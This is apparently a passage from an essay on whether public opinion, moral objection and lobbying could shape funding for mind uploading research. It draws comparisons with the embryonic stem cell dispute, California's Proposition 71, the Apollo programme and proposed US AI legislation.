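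Violations of Sen. Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on artificial superintelligence could bring up to 20 years in prison, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Greg Casar, its sponsor in the House, has since proposed a narrower bill against AI that improves itself. djbinder thought money spent on emulation would make AI safer only if governments halted AI development, so such a halt could strengthen the case for funding emulation.

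*The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft of a rival Republican proposal, counts as AI any "artificial system designed to think or act like a human", a phrase that US defence law has used since 2018. That definition easily covers an emulation. But the draft limits an AI *model* to numbers calculated by machine learning on training data. This would exclude an emulation with settings read directly from a scan, but might include one with settings fitted to brain recordings by machine learning. Two laboratories that copied the same brain by these different methods could therefore face different rules.

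### Do research budgets follow opinion?

Government policy often moves in the direction of public opinion, but not reliably. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined 357 significant changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979, and checked whether policy had changed a year later. It had moved the same way in 43 per cent of cases and the opposite way in 22 per cent, and had not changed in a third. Policy matched opinion more often when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and concerned an issue people cared about. Their method cannot rule out that some event moved both opinion and policy.

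Christopher Wlezien compared budgets with answers to a question American pollsters have asked since the 1970s, on whether the government spends too much or too little in various areas. He found that spending tends to follow preferences, and that the public asks for less once spending rises. In a 2004 comparison of spending areas, the link was stronger in those that mattered more politically. Few voters choose a candidate based on research policy, so these findings give little reason to expect research budgets to track polls closely.

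An experiment by Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. In 2008, before New Mexico's legislators voted on a spending plan from the governor, the researchers polled voters across the state and gave a randomly chosen half of the 70 House members the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wished. A poll can therefore change a spending vote when politicians did not already know what their voters thought. No legislator has district poll results on uploading. If one did, they might have little influence, because politicians can guess that few voters would remember the vote.

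Organised patients seem to influence medical research funding more than the general public does. Rachel Kahn Best studied US government funding for 53 diseases over 19 years, ending in 2007. Each extra $1,000 that a disease's advocates spent on lobbying was associated with about $25,000 more research money the following year. Advocates may lobby hardest when they already expect an increase, so lobbying may not have caused the whole difference. Still, diseases with an organised group did better than those without one. The nearest equivalent for uploading is people who have paid for brain preservation, and only a few hundred of them are in storage.

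### Embryonic stem cells

The best-studied case of moral objection to research is the American dispute over human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. Scientists obtained them by destroying embryos a few days old, which many religious people regard as killing. On 9 August 2001 President Bush announced that federal money could pay only for research on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still make new lines with private or state money.

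For nearly eight years, a minority with strong convictions and the president's support prevailed over a growing majority that accepted embryonic stem cell research. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought the research morally acceptable rose from 52 per cent in 2002 to 64 per cent in 2007. In 2006 and 2007 Congress passed bills to loosen the limits on federal funding, but Bush vetoed both. The rules changed in March 2009, soon after Barack Obama took office, when support had slipped a little.

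Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated the effect of the limits by comparing the number of American papers on these cells after 2001 with the number expected from earlier output and trends elsewhere. Output was 35 to 40 per cent lower than expected. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, after which researchers at elite universities and those with foreign partners made up much of it. The limits therefore slowed the field and concentrated it in richer institutions.

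In California, public opinion directly increased research funding. In November 2004, 59 per cent of voters approved Proposition 71, which authorised $3 billion in state bonds for stem cell research over about ten years. That was about $300 million a year, compared with the roughly $24 million the NIH spent on human embryonic stem cells in 2004.

But winning the money took more than public approval. A property developer, Robert Klein, led the campaign after one of his children developed diabetes, and its supporters spent over $30 million against less than $1 million on the other side. Opponents included Catholic bishops and some feminists who supported abortion rights but worried about weak oversight and women being paid for eggs. By 2020 the original funds were running out, and voters approved another $5.5 billion with only 51 per cent in favour. The federal restriction that had made the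 first vote seem urgent was gone, and promised cures had been slow to arrive. The new measure reserved $1.5 billion for diseases of the brain and nervous system, a more popular cause than mind uploading.

### Apollo

The US government also funded the Apollo programme for years without majority public support. Polls collected by Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, show that through the 1960s between 45 and 60 per cent of Americans usually thought the government was spending too much on space. A majority considered Apollo worth its cost in only one poll, taken around the first Moon landing in July 1969. The programme cost about $25 billion, not adjusted for inflation, and NASA received 4.4 per cent of federal spending in 1966.

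Presidents funded Apollo because they wanted to beat the Soviet Union, and manufacturers across the country had contracts to protect. Most opponents thought it was a waste of money and had no moral objection strong enough to organise around. Public doubt may still have had a small effect. NASA's budget began to fall before the first landing, and the agency later cancelled the last three planned missions, though the Vietnam War was also drawing on the federal budget.

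### Promises and disappointment

Scientists and investors can win funding without the support of most voters if they persuade a few people who control budgets. Harro van Lente, one of the founders of the sociology of expectations in science, described a cycle in which researchers make a promise, a funder accepts it, and the promise turns into a list of requirements for the next project. Other laboratories join so as not to be left out, and young scientists train for the work, which helps make the original promise look credible.

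In his 1990 history of missile guidance, Donald MacKenzie observed that the people who build a technology know its weaknesses and people far from it distrust it, while those in between, such as managers and users, tend to be the most confident. Funders are often in this middle group. The same pattern may explain why the MIT student Davy Deng met more enthusiasm for emulation in Silicon Valley than among Boston's neuroscientists.

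In a 2024 study, Hao Peng and colleagues tested whether confident language attracts money. They searched the full text of tens of thousands of funded and rejected applications to the NIH, the US National Science Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark for promotional words such as "groundbreaking". Proposals with the highest share of such words were up to twice as likely to win funding. These proposals were also more innovative by the team's measures and led to papers that were cited more, so the study does not show that reviewers were fooled. Applicants with better ideas may write about them more boldly.

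Research funding can fall quickly when promises fail. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that AI had fallen far short of its forecasts, and the council cut support at most universities. Henry Markram's claim that he could build a human brain within ten years drew a similar reaction, though most of the money went to other neuroscience within the Human Brain Project. Work can also continue after enthusiasm fades. Annette Ruef and Jochen Markard found that press excitement about fuel cells for heating buildings faded in the early 2000s, but companies and public programmes largely carried on, as belief in cleaner energy had survived the disappointment with one product.

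### How uploading compares

Uploading raises the same moral objection that made stem cells so divisive. Disapproval of uploading is higher among people who value purity and, in the United States, among religious people. A committed minority of this kind held back federal money for stem cell research for eight years. Opponents of uploading can also point to a specific act. Destroying an embryo was an easy place for lawmakers to draw a line, and so would be slicing up a dead patient's brain or starting to preserve it before the heart has stopped.

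Mind uploading, like stem cell research, has a distant payoff, which exposes the field to disappointment. Stem cell campaigners in 2004 could promise cures within a decade or two, and even that delay probably lost them votes in 2020. The surveyed neuroscientists' median date for a human emulation is 2125, so hardly anyone who voted for uploading research would live to use the result. Funders who want visible progress have to settle for work on fly and mouse brains.

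Public awareness of uploading is much lower than it was of stem cells, which were on front pages, in a president's televised address and in two national elections. Most people have never had to form a view of uploading that anyone would act on, and politicians gain nothing from opposing it. Uploading also lacks the patients and parents who campaigned for stem cell research.

The funding sources differ even more. Bush could slow a field with one announcement because academic biologists depended on federal grants. A ban on federal money for "mind uploading" would stop almost nothing, because the grants that help it are awarded for other purposes. A ban broad enough to matter would have to include connectomics, and neuroscientists who do not care about uploading would fight it. Private donors such as Dmitry Itskov can fund the work without federal approval.

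This protection may not last. At the prices Schons expects, a foundation or a single rich donor could pay for the first accurate emulation of a fly. A human emulation would cost about as much as Apollo did in 1960s dollars, before any overruns. A project of that size would probably need funding from a government or a very large company, and politicians would then have to defend it by name.
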